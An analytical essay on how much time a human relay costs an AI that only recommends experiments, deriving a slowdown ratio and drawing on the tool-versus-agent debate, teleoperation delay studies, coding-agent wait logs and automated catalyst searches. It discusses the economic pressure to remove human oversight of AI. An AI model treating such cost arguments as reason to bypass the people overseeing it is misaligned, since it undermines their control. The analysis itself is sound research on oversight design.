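# Human relay delay compared with experiment length as a measure of what AI autonomy is worth

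## Why an AI that only recommends experiments might lose to one that runs them

A human relay is a person who carries out the web searches, measurements or laboratory experiments that an AI recommends, or passes them on to whoever or whatever will, and brings back the results. Some researchers who worry about AI systems acting on their own favor this kind of arrangement because nothing happens outside the computer unless a person makes it happen. Its most obvious drawback is delay, because an AI that runs its own experiments can start the next one as soon as it has analyzed the last, while an AI with a human relay has to wait for the person each time. How much the wait matters depends on how long the experiments take.

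Finding out who built the organ in the church where a certain composer married takes several searches. An AI with access to a search engine looks up the marriage to find the name of the church, searches for the church's history, learns that the organ dates from a later rebuilding, and searches for the builder. Each search takes seconds. An AI without that access has to write out each query and wait for someone to run it and paste back the results. Both may well choose the same three queries in the same order and find the same name, but the second takes longer by the time the person needs to notice and carry out each request.

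### Tools, oracles and agents

An AI that carries out the actions it chooses is called an agent AI, and one that only recommends actions is usually called a tool AI or an oracle. The case for building tools owes most to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post by Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The post criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of highly capable AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

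Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to see another, and the program isn't designed to trick anyone into taking the one it displays. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a user. Since most software keeps the two steps separate, a programmer can usually replace execution with a summary, or the reverse.

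Karnofsky wrote that an AI of general, human-level ability running as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI running as an agent. People sometimes remember this as the stronger claim that a tool would be nearly as useful as an agent. A tool could be extraordinarily useful and still be much less useful than an agent, and most of the later argument has been about the size of that difference.

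The word "oracle" was already in use in this debate the year before, when Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed by email a computer that would report what different actions would lead to and take none of them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, passed on a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: oracles answer questions, genies fulfill wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky later objected to "oracle" where it suggested an agent with goals of its own, locked in a box. Whether the system has its own goals matters a good deal for whether anyone should trust its answers, but it doesn't affect timing, because a person still has to act on what the tool or oracle reports.

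Critics had told Karnofsky that gathering data is itself a kind of action, and possibly a dangerous one. He replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a few safe, predetermined ways of collecting more. Where further data would help, it could explain what it suggested collecting and why. People could then drop particular stages of human review once those stages had proved reliable. The 2012 proposal therefore already included a human relay for experiments and a way to reduce it gradually.

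Tallinn asked whether groups running rival systems would face "enormous strategic pressure" to reduce the time their AI sat idle, for instance while waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed but did not think this was very relevant, since the first group to switch on such a powerful system would probably win outright. His answer assumes that one group is far ahead, but idle time matters when several groups have systems of about equal strength.

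The proposal still has serious backers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. They argue that an AI can generate hypotheses and design good experiments to test them without human-like agency. They foresee its first use as a tool for human scientists, so someone else would run the experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for such a predictor, from a team led by Yoshua Bengio. However, Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview from April of that year, reports that Bengio has extended the design and now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees.

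### The economic argument and Amdahl's law

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which makes one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic part of the argument starts with customers, who want an outcome that an agent can deliver and a tool can only advise on. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving there. People in the loop are also expensive, hard to recruit in sufficient numbers (the essay's example is pilots for American military drones), prone to mistakes, and slow. As an example of mistakes, Gwern says that in "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, human errors increasingly decided games from around 2007, and some were as trivial as a misclick. The essay uses Amdahl's law to explain why human slowness matters.

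Amdahl's law takes its name from a short paper by Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against the expectation that the big gains in computing would come from linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions executed in production work went on housekeeping, such as managing data, and this part apparently had to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping, but cutting it to a third looked highly improbable. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the total gain to between five and seven times. We can reconstruct the lower figure from the halved housekeeping. Of 100 units of work, 40 are housekeeping, and halving them leaves 20. If the other 60 units took no time, the job would still take 20 units, a fifth of the original time.

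Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries the name appears in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), among many other places. If a fraction p of a job can be spread over N processors and the remainder cannot, the speedup is

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N),

and however large N becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − p). The same reasoning covers any process in which one part gets faster and another does not. Gwern gives the case of a step that takes 10% of the time. Abolish that step and the process gains very little: a job of 100 minutes now takes 90, so output per hour rises by about 11% (the essay rounds this to 10%).

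Gwern's main illustration is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the program accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the rest of the system can never make it more than twice as fast. For example, if each decision took two seconds (unrealistically long for this kind of trading, but easy to calculate with), the person would account for one second, and that second would remain even if everything else were instantaneous.

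A rival that removes the person has no such minimum delay, and its lead widens as the technology improves. At first the rival needs one second and the firm with the human overseer needs two, so the rival is twice as fast. If better software then cuts the machine's share from one second to a tenth of a second for both firms, the person still takes one second. The firm with the overseer now needs 1.1 seconds and its rival 0.1, which makes the rival eleven times as fast. This is the reasoning behind Gwern's remark that the gain from replacing the human increases greatly as the AI gets better.

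The example works because nearly everything in a trading decision, apart from the person, is computation and communication, which engineers can keep speeding up. Other kinds of work have steps that better software can't speed up. The same essay describes an AI that picks out promising drug molecules, which doctors then test in medical trials, and software can't make patients respond to a drug sooner. If the trial lasts months, the afternoon a doctor spends reading the AI's recommendation is a small part of the total, and removing the doctor would speed up the work very little. Amdahl's law applies to both cases, but it supports removing the person only in trading.

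*The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the law to AI-assisted work. AI agents replace the processors, and the part that is hard to speed up is human thinking about whatever is new in a task. A person who only relays a query the AI has already chosen does none of this thinking, so all of that person's delay could in principle be removed. It is still unclear how much removing it would help.

### The argument from self-chosen data

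Gwern puts more weight on the second argument, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Some data are far more informative than others, and a system that picks its own data can choose the informative ones. Researchers who analyze a clinical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions absent from the human records.

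The essay also cites a theoretical result on a toy problem, where a learner that can choose its examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reduce its error rate to ε, rather than on the order of 1/ε. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that threshold to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures, the engineer would probably need a thousand or more tests to get two results within a degree of each other on either side of the threshold. An engineer who chooses each temperature based on the last result would start at 512, then try 256 or 768, and finish after ten tests, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

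This argument is powerful against a system that can never obtain new data. Such a system, Gwern writes, "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset." But the tool that Karnofsky described could recommend what data to collect. An oracle that can say "now test at 768 degrees" still chooses each test, so it needs ten tests, just as an agent does.

Many of the other choices on Gwern's list are made entirely inside the computer, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep calculating, and how fast to adjust a network during training. A rule that a person must carry out the AI's experiments doesn't affect these choices. AlphaGo's training would be hopelessly slow if a person had to relay every move in its games against itself, but the rule is hardly meant to prevent games inside a computer.

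Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool. If the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, a condition the essay itself states, the proof establishes the direction of the difference but not its size.

### How much time does the relay cost?

For an oracle that recommends its own queries, much of the argument about intelligence becomes an argument about time. Suppose that in the ten temperature tests, the person needs ten minutes to pass on each recommendation and report the result. The ten relays add an hour and forty minutes. If each test takes one second, an agent finishes in about ten seconds, while the oracle takes more than an hour and a half. If each test takes a day, the agent needs ten days, and the relays make the oracle less than 1% slower.

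Writers on human oversight have tended to discuss the delay without this comparison. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes up the objection that the human in the loop becomes a bottleneck, concedes it for some time-critical applications, and answers that for many complex tasks a slight delay is acceptable if human input makes success much more likely. Whether a delay is slight depends on what it delays. (Whether lost time is a fair measure of lost value is a separate matter.)

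Practice has since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. Eleven years after Karnofsky's post, a commenter in the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* judged that Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning text-generating models into agents as fast as they could. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes current agents as carrying out many steps without direct human involvement and producing intermediate results faster than users can meaningfully review them. This is good evidence that people want agents, but weaker evidence about delay, since users may simply dislike copying queries into a search engine. It also comes largely from work such as programming, where each step is short.

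Gwern's essay uses Amdahl's law and gives examples ranging from trading to drug trials, but it doesn't compare the human delay with the length of the experiment. Adding that comparison makes the general case for agents specific to each field, since the result depends on how long the person takes and how long the search or experiment would have taken anyway.

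## The ratio of relay delay to step length

Suppose an AI chooses a series of searches or experiments and receives each result before choosing the next. Each search or experiment is one step, and the AI's pace depends on three lengths of time. The step duration, e, is how long the search or experiment takes to run. The model time, t, is how long the AI takes to read a result and choose the next step. The relay latency, h, is the extra time each step takes because a person relays recommendations and results between the AI and the experiment. It includes the wait before the person notices a recommendation and acts on it, and any wait between the end of the experiment and the person's report of the result.

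### Deriving the slowdown

An AI that runs its own steps needs e + t for each of them. If every step depends on the one before, n steps take

n(e + t).

With a human relay each step also costs h, so the same n steps take

n(e + t + h).

Dividing the time with a relay by the time without one gives the slowdown:

slowdown = n(e + t + h) / n(e + t) = 1 + h/(e + t).

The fraction h/(e + t) is the latency ratio. When it equals 1, the AI spends as long waiting for the person as on everything else together, and the work takes twice as long. The inverse of the slowdown is the share of the autonomous pace that survives, which in this case is a half. (The formula fails when steps run in parallel or the person relays several at once.)

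The results below are for 100 steps at three different step lengths, assuming that a person always needs ten minutes per relay and ignoring model time for now.

| Step duration | Time without a relay | Time with a relay | Slowdown | Share of autonomous pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 16 hours 50 minutes | 101 times | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 2 times | 50% |
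| 48 hours | 200 days | 200 days 16 hours 40 minutes | 1.003 times | 99.7% |

The same person, equally prompt in all three cases, makes the searches about a hundred times slower and the two-day experiments about 0.3% slower.

The time lost is 16 hours and 40 minutes in every row, because each row has 100 relays of ten minutes. The slowdown does not depend on the number of steps, but the time lost does, since it equals n times h. Judging whether a relay is tolerable therefore requires both figures. The question about the organ builder took three searches, so ten-minute relays would add half an hour. That delay may be perfectly acceptable if nobody needs the answer until the next day, even though the slowdown is 101 times. A thousand such searches would have the same slowdown but lose almost a week.

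Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up part of a process, and the slowdown formula applies it in reverse, to a fast process to which someone adds a slow part. If s is the person's share of the total time with a relay, h/(e + t + h), then by Amdahl's law removing the person's delay makes the process 1/(1 − s) times as fast. This equals (e + t + h)/(e + t), which is the slowdown formula. In the trading example from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the person accounts for half of each decision's delay, so the latency ratio is 1.

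The ratio is more convenient than the person's share because an observer can calculate it by timing the person and the experiment separately, even if the two have never been combined. Finding the share requires timing the whole process with the person in it.

The latency ratio improves when experiments get slower. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, describes the same problem with a similar fraction, the effort a person spends instructing a robot divided by the sum of that effort and the time the robot can then work unattended. That fraction concerns the person's attention and the latency ratio concerns the AI's waiting, but both have a denominator that grows when the machinery slows down. The paper notes that a slower robot can go longer without instructions, even though it takes longer to reach its destination. Likewise, a laboratory that replaced a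 ten-minute test with a two-day one would reduce its slowdown from 2 to 1.003, but its research would take far longer. The slowdown is therefore useful for comparing two ways of carrying out the same steps, but a poor guide to which steps to carry out.

### What counts as relay latency

Suppose an AI recommends an experiment on some enzymes. A technician sees the message two hours later, spends 40 minutes pipetting and leaves the samples to react overnight. If a laboratory robot would also need about 40 minutes to pipette the samples, the pipetting is part of the step length, because the AI would have to wait for it even without a human relay. The two hours before the technician sees the message are relay delay, and so is any time between the end of the reaction and the technician's return the next morning.

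If a technician takes 40 minutes to do a job that a robot could do in ten, the extra 30 minutes also count as relay delay. If no robot can do the job, all 40 minutes count as step length. Relay delay therefore depends on the alternative to the technician, and a better robot can increase it even if the technician works at the same speed. A technician who is faster than the robot makes up for some of the waiting.

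People who study remote-controlled robots distinguish a late start from slow work. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) had people pick up toy blocks, stir in a cake pan and trace handwriting with a robot arm that they steered by moving their own arms. In some trials the robot responded a quarter, a half or three quarters of a second late. In others it responded without the added wait but moved more slowly, by amounts chosen to produce roughly equal lags. The participants quickly adapted to the slow robot but not to the late one. This finding may not carry over to waiting for a laboratory result, which is quite unlike steering an arm continuously, but it is a good reason not to assume that delays of equal length do equal harm.

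People more often confuse the length of a step with the length of a project. "This research takes a month" could describe a single experiment that runs for 30 days, to which our ten-minute relay adds ten minutes. It could also describe about 259,000 ten-second steps done one after another, which would take about five years with a ten-minute relay after each one.

Most projects mix short and long steps, and for these the formula works with the average length of a step. Suppose an AI makes 100 six-second searches to design one experiment, which then takes 48 hours. Without a relay, the project takes 48 hours and ten minutes. If a person relays every step, 101 relays add 16 hours and 50 minutes, and the project takes about 35% longer. A calculation based only on the experiment would give 0.3%, which is far too low because the searches account for nearly all of the relays but only ten minutes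 of the project's original length.

So far the model time has been zero. Suppose instead that the AI needs 20 seconds to read each result and choose the next search. A six-second search then takes 26 seconds, and the ten-minute relay makes the work take about 24 times as long, rather than 101 times. If the search took a tenth of a second, an autonomous AI would still need 20.1 seconds per step. Making the search 60 times faster would therefore shorten each step by less than a quarter without the relay, and by less than 1% with it. As the search time approaches zero, the slowdown rises toward a limit of 1 + h/t, which is 31 here.

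A faster model increases the slowdown. If the model time fell from 20 seconds to two, the slowdown for six-second searches would rise from 24-fold to 76-fold. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* claims for this reason that replacing the human becomes more valuable as the AI improves. However, the hours lost to the person wouldn't change, because the person would still take ten minutes per search. An autonomous AI could just do more in that time.

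### Early tests with remote-controlled machines

The derivation assumes that a delay adds its own length to each step and changes nothing else, so the AI chooses the same number of steps, equally well, whether or not it has to wait. This assumption could easily be wrong. Engineers tested something close to it in the 1960s, when considering how to operate machinery in space from the ground. In their experiments, a person took the AI's role and a communication link caused the delay, but the person still had to act, wait for the result and act again.

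A signal took five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back through a relay satellite, according to *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970). McCandlish (1967) recalled in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that some people had thought a transmission delay would make it impossible to handle objects remotely. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) set out to measure how a delay would affect a simple task.

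The operators used a control to steer a two-fingered gripper, which could move in two directions and close on a small block. Each command reached the gripper after 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The operators could see the gripper clearly but not the control in their hands. With a delay, anyone who kept moving the control until the gripper reached the block would overshoot, because the gripper would still have up to 3.2 seconds of commands to carry out.

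Most operators worked out for themselves how to avoid this. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, called their method "move-and-wait". The operator makes a movement without seeing its effect, waits for the gripper to catch up, then corrects any remaining error and waits again. Each cycle is a step in the sense used here, because the operator sees the result of one movement before choosing the next.

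If operators wait once per movement, it should be possible to calculate how long a task will take. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a formula for this, which they take from the control theorists Hokayem and Spong. With simpler letters, it is

T = r + Σ(mᵢ + wᵢ) + (r + d)N + g + d.

Here N is the number of movements, which depends on the difficulty of the task, and d is the delay. The operator's reaction time is r, the i-th movement lasts mᵢ and is followed by a pause of wᵢ, and closing the gripper takes g. The delay occurs once for each movement and once for the grasp, so it adds (N + 1)d to the task time if the other quantities stay the same. For example, an operator who needs five movements and a grasp would lose 6 seconds with a delay of 1.0 second and 19.2 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds. If we write n for N + 1 and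 h for d, the lost time is nh, as it is for the human relay.

The prediction held up well. Sheridan and Ferrell concluded that "under certain circumstances" measurements that didn't depend on the delay were enough to predict how long a task would take with it. Two years later Ferrell reported that a modified method, using data from trials without delay, gave accurate predictions for complex tasks as well as simple ones. According to Black, the prediction needs only the length of the delay, the time the task takes without it, and the number of separate movements the task requires.

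Black, a student of Sheridan's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated the test with a more capable machine, a mechanical arm and hand that copied the operator's movements in all directions. To delay the picture of the arm, Black recorded it on one video recorder and ran the tape 26.25 inches to another, which played it back 3.5 seconds later. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, each in an easier and a harder version. They did each version ten times with the delay and ten times without it, for a total of 360 trials.

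All three students adopted move-and-wait, although nobody had suggested it and they didn't know the earlier studies. On average, task time rose linearly with the number of waits. Each wait added slightly more than the 3.5-second delay, which is consistent with the operator needing a moment to react when the picture catches up. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay, but Black called this factor a coincidence because a different delay would have produced a different factor. For the same reason, the claim that "a human relay makes research ten times slower" would mean nothing unless the relay delay and step length were also given.

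### When waiting changes the work

Black's experiment also showed that the simple formula can go wrong because a delay can change n. Without a delay, the students compensated for the flat television picture by moving the object rapidly back and forth until it seemed to be in the right place. With a delay of 3.5 seconds they couldn't do this, because each tiny movement would have required its own wait. They had to work differently, and the parts of the task needing the most precision suffered most.

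Morfield, Wiesen and colleagues (1969) tested the assumption more directly in *Initial Experiments on the Effects of System Delay on On-Line Problem-Solving*. They solved problems on a computer that delayed its replies by about 1 to 100 seconds. For each problem, they took the total time and subtracted the number of replies multiplied by the delay. If a delay adds only the time spent waiting, the remainder, which they called the net completion time, should be the same at every delay.

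Net completion time changed with the delay, but not in the same direction for every task. In the simplest task, the computer displayed two parallel curves, and the user had to bend a straight line until it lay between them, adding one bump at a time. Net completion time fell as the delay grew, because users planned the next bump while they waited and often typed the command in advance. They also seemed to use slightly fewer commands when each one was slow, though this result was not quite statistically reliable. In two more realistic experiments, net completion time rose with the delay, and Morfield and colleagues suspected that long waits were distracting. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only four subjects, all of whom also wrote the paper, but the opposite effects make it hard to believe that waiting is always neutral.

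An AI can use the wait to plan its response to the likely results. At best, all the model time then overlaps with the relay delay, which saves 20 seconds in a step of more than ten minutes. Distraction seems less likely to be a problem for an AI, since it can resume from exactly where it stopped.

The number of steps could matter much more. An AI that must wait ten minutes for each search has more reason to choose its searches carefully than one that can search in six seconds. Suppose the wait leads it to make 20 careful searches instead of 100 careless ones. With the model time again at zero, the job takes 3 hours and 22 minutes, which is about 20 times as long as the autonomous AI needs, rather than 101 times. In such a case, the formula overstates the slowdown from the relay, provided that the 20 searches find as much as the 100 would have.

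Slowdown alone can understate the effect of a delay, because much of the effect may appear as error when time is limited. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (2014), people guided a robot along a set path. Once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause, which took longer but kept the robot close to the path. When the experimenters imposed a time limit and a pace to discourage the pauses, accuracy got substantially worse beyond the same delay, and some people failed to finish within the 90 seconds allowed. An AI under pressure to finish on time could similarly skip a check that it would have made if checking were quick.

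The robotics researchers also looked for ways to wait less often. Farajiparvar and colleagues credit Ferrell and Sheridan with introducing "supervisory control", in which a controller at the far end carries out small parts of the task by itself and the operator sends only the larger instructions. McCandlish tried this in a simulation, with automatic routines for picking up a block, finding the hole it belonged in, and lowering and releasing it. The routines relieved the operators' perceptual burden more than they shortened the task, so supervisory control does not necessarily save much time.

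For a human relay, the equivalent is to let the AI take the short steps on its own and have a person relay the long ones. In the project with 100 searches and one two-day experiment, relaying every step adds almost 17 hours, while relaying only the experiment adds ten minutes.

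## How long a human relay takes

Most of the examples so far use an assumed delay of ten minutes per relay. The delay may be less than a minute if the person is at the keyboard, or more than sixty hours if they have just left for the weekend. How much time an autonomous AI would save depends heavily on which of these is closer to the usual delay.

### What a person does during a relay

Suppose an AI recommends a database search at 2:00, while the person is writing an email. The person notices the message at 2:07, spends a minute reading it and another minute deciding whether to run the search, and takes 30 seconds to paste the query into the database. Pasting the results back after the search takes another 30 seconds. The relay latency is ten minutes, seven of which passed before the person noticed the message.

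Better tools can shorten the reading, the acting and the reporting back. The AI could put a one-sentence reason above each query, the person could run the query by pressing a button, and software could return the results. If this cut the reading to 20 seconds and eliminated the pasting, the relay would still take 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Deciding is harder to shorten, because a person who approves everything at a glance isn't checking much. A laboratory could approve some kinds of step in advance, much as Karnofsky suggested dropping stages of review that had proved reliable. The AI would then be running those steps without a relay.

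An alert speeds up a person's response only if they are free to act and don't yet know that there is something to do. *Analysis of User Submission Behavior on HPC and HTC* (Ferreira da Silva, 2016) looked at 78,782 jobs that scientists ran on Mira, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. For 17,736 of these, the user had asked for an email when the job finished. The average time before the user submitted another job was nearly identical with and without the email. Users who ask for emails may differ from those who don't, and the analysis left out gaps of more than eight hours. Still, the most likely explanation is that people were busy with something else.

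### How long coding agents wait for people

Logs from AI coding agents show how long the agents wait for a developer's next request. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from their own everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The logs cover 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Both programs record the time of every message, model output and tool call by default. Zhu and colleagues deleted the text and disguised the users' identities but kept the times.

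A human wait is defined here as the time between the last recorded event in a session and the user's next message. Usually the agent has finished a request, and the user is reading the output, thinking and typing the next one. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes, about 33 times as long. Ninety percent of waits lasted 20.6 minutes or less, and 99% lasted 13.9 hours or less.

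The mean matters more than the median for a long series of relays, because the total wait is the number of waits multiplied by the mean. Suppose a person answers nine times after one minute and once after eight hours. Multiplying the median of one minute by ten gives ten minutes, but the actual total is 8 hours and 9 minutes, or ten times the mean of 48.9 minutes. The h in the slowdown formula therefore has to be the mean relay latency. In TraceLab, 100 waits would take 2 hours and 20 minutes at the median, but they take about 78 hours at the mean.

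A few very long waits account for most of this total. Nine tenths of the waits lasted 20.6 minutes or less, so together they contribute at most 18.5 minutes to the mean wait of 46.7 minutes. The longest tenth therefore accounts for at least 60% of all the waiting. When Zhu and colleagues counted every wait of more than an hour as one hour, the average human waiting time per session fell from 7.6 hours to 1.2.

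The median is a better guide for someone who needs only one or two relays. A single wait has a one in ten chance of exceeding 20.6 minutes. If waits were independent, the chance of at least one that long would be 65% in ten relays, and the chance of at least one longer than 13.9 hours would be 63% in 100 relays. But long waits probably come at the end of the day, so a person who does ten relays in one sitting may well avoid them.

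These waits are only a rough substitute for relay latency. They run too high partly because a developer has to decide what to ask for next, while a human relay already has the AI's recommendation. Some of the longest gaps also probably occurred because the developer had no use for the session until days later, which hardly counts as holding up the agent. Sessions that were never resumed bias the figures in the other direction, since they contribute no final wait even if the agent had asked a question. The sample also comes from a single research community, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the results may not generalize to other organizations or kinds of work. The large difference between the median and the mean probably carries over to human relays better than either number does.

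The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now has a larger dataset, SyFI Coding Trace v2, with 8,058 sessions by 52 users up to July 24, 2026. The mean wait is 39.5 minutes, the median is again 1.4 minutes, the 90th percentile is 15.2 minutes and the 99th is 11.2 hours. Waits of more than an hour are 3.6% of the waits in Claude Code and 5.1% of those in Codex, but they account for about 90% of the total waiting time. The longest wait was about 31 days.

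Version 2 also includes some waits that more closely resemble a human relay, because the agent stopped in the middle of a task. Claude Code's ExitPlanMode tool shows the user a plan and waits for approval. According to SyFI TraceLab, 672 uses of it took about 239 hours in total, or about 21 minutes each on average. Users only had to read a plan and accept or reject it, not think of a new request, yet the average wait was still more than half as long as the average between requests. The delay around each of Codex's ordinary commands, which includes any wait for approval but not the time spent running the command, was much shorter, with a median of 0.16 seconds and a 99th percentile of 10.2 seconds. Presumably most of these commands ran without needing approval.

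### Nights and weekends

Even a prompt person has to sleep. Suppose someone relays every result instantly, but only between 9 and 5 from Monday to Friday, and steps end at random times throughout the week. That person is unavailable for 16 hours on each of four weeknights and for 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning.

A week has 168 hours, so the chance that a step ends during a gap of g hours is g/168. If it does, it waits g/2 hours on average. Each gap therefore adds g²/336 hours to the average wait, and the total is

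(4 × 16² + 64²) / 336 = 5,120 / 336 ≈ 15.2 hours.

The weekend contributes 12.2 of these hours. It is no longer than the four weeknights combined, but a step that ends on Friday evening waits much longer than one that ends on Tuesday evening. The same calculation gives the average wait for other working hours.

| When the person is available | Hours available per week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
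| 9 to 5, Monday to Friday | 40 | 15.2 hours |
| 9 to 5, every day | 56 | 5.3 hours |
| 14 hours a day, every day | 98 | 2.1 hours |
| Always | 168 | 0 |

Adding two weekend shifts cuts the wait by almost two thirds. The person's speed during the day hardly affects it. If each relay took ten minutes rather than no time, the average wait with ordinary office hours would rise from 15.2 hours to about 15.4.

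An average wait of 15.2 hours adds 32% to the length of a two-day experiment, rather than the 0.3% in the earlier table. Good timing can reduce this delay. If each experiment takes exactly 48 hours and the first starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, the next two start at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and Friday. The third ends on Sunday morning, and the next starts 24 hours later. The laboratory completes three experiments a week instead of three and a half, so the work takes about 17% longer.

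The assumption that steps end at random times fails for short steps. When each step depends on the one before, it can start only after the person has relayed the last result, so nearly all steps end during working hours. With ten-minute steps and an instant relay, the AI completes 48 steps per working day, or 240 a week, while an autonomous AI would complete 1,008. The relay makes the work 4.2 times slower, which is the 168 hours in a week divided by the 40 the person works. The result is much the same for six-second steps. If the person also takes ten minutes to relay each result, the AI completes only 120 steps a week and the work is 8.4 times slower, compared with 2 times slower if the person were available around the clock.

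### The "human lag" in a search for catalysts

*By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* (Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues, 2022) compares manual and automated searches for catalysts by computer simulation, and includes waits of this kind in the comparison. The simulations used density functional theory, which calculates a material's properties from the distribution of its electrons. To find out how strongly a molecule sticks to a metal surface, a researcher first simulates the bare surface and then the surface with the molecule attached. In the traditional version of the search, the first calculation took 21 hours and the second took 46.

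Kavalsky and colleagues timed a researcher preparing calculations and collecting the results by hand. The six tasks took 49 minutes in total, and software did them in about 15 seconds. The calculations could also stop at unpredictable times, with an error to fix or a job to resubmit, and nobody can watch them continuously. The paper calls the resulting delay "human lag" and estimates it by simulating a million jobs that finish at random times and each wait for the researcher's next checkpoint.

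Under the supplement's assumptions, the researcher checks every couple of hours from 9 to 5 on weekdays, so the average lag is one hour. A job that finishes between 5 and 11 in the evening waits until 11, an average of three hours, and one that finishes during the night waits until 9 in the morning, an average of five. At weekends the researcher checks only once, and the average lag is 24 hours.

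The average lag can be calculated without the simulation. On weekdays it is (8 × 1 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 5)/24, or about 3.2 hours, and including the weekend gives (5 × 3.2 + 2 × 24)/7, or about 9.1 hours. The paper's table of results lists 9 hours under job resubmission and error handling, but in the supplement's model all of that time is spent waiting for the researcher to check. This lag is shorter than the 15.2 hours derived above, even though the researcher is slower during the day, because the researcher also checks at 11 at night and once each weekend.

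With one lag of 9 hours per calculation, the latency ratio is about 0.43 for the 21-hour calculation and 0.2 for the 46-hour one. The actual loss may be greater. In its overall comparison, the paper allows 72 hours, including human lag, for each calculation with a molecule attached. That is 26 hours more than the calculation itself takes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Three 9-hour lags would roughly account for it, for example if a job stopped twice before it finished, but this is a guess.

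Kavalsky and colleagues estimate that automation makes the whole search about ten times faster. It would be easy to read this as the gain from removing the human, but much of it has other causes. Better starting positions for the molecule, along with better settings, shortened the calculation from 46 hours to 20. A machine-learning program that chose which material to test next found the good candidates with about a third as many tests as a random search. The time per calculation therefore fell from 72 hours to 20, a factor of 3.6, and needing only a third as many calculations brings the total to nearly 11. (The paper's higher figure of 15 to 20 times comes from replacing most of the calculations with quick machine-learned approximations.)

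An AI with a human relay could have made most of the same improvements by recommending the better starting positions and the next material to test, while the researcher submitted the jobs. If the lag stayed at 26 hours, each calculation would take 46 hours rather than 20, so the search would take 2.3 times as long. With a single 9-hour lag, it would take 1.45 times as long. Both figures depend on assumed working habits, which Kavalsky and colleagues acknowledge vary between researchers.

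### People take longer to return to longer jobs

In the catalyst model, the average lag is the same for any job that ends at a random time, however long it ran, but supercomputer users were slower to return after longer jobs. Shmueli and Feitelson, in *Uncovering the Effect of System Performance on User Behavior*, examined records made between 1995 and 2003 on five large parallel computers. They measured the time from the end of each job to the same user's next submission, excluding cases where the user submitted the next job before the previous one had finished.

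| Time from submitting the job to its end | Median wait before the next job |
|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 4 to 9 minutes |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 10 to 19 minutes |
| 15 to 45 minutes | 17 to 50 minutes |
| 45 to 135 minutes | 2 to 3¼ hours |
| Over 135 minutes | 9 to 12 hours |

The total time a job took affected how soon users submitted their next one much more than the proportion of that time spent in the queue did. On one of the machines, users submitted 72% of their next jobs within 20 minutes if the last had taken less than five minutes, but only 55% if it had taken between five and 15 minutes. Shmueli and Feitelson suggest that people who expect a long job don't wait for it, while people who expect a short one lose patience when it stays in the queue.

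Users tend to wait longer before submitting another job after a long one, and this seems to be only partly because longer jobs are more likely to end when the user has gone home. Schlagkamp, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Consecutive Job Submission Behavior at Mira Supercomputer*, counted only gaps of less than eight hours, to keep within a single working day, and still found the pattern. The median wait was about 7 minutes after small jobs that had spent little time in the queue, and about 94 minutes after large jobs that had spent most of their time there. The researchers suggest that users may need more time to study the results of a complex job and plan the next. An AI would do that thinking itself, and it would count as model time, so a human relay might be considerably faster than these users were.

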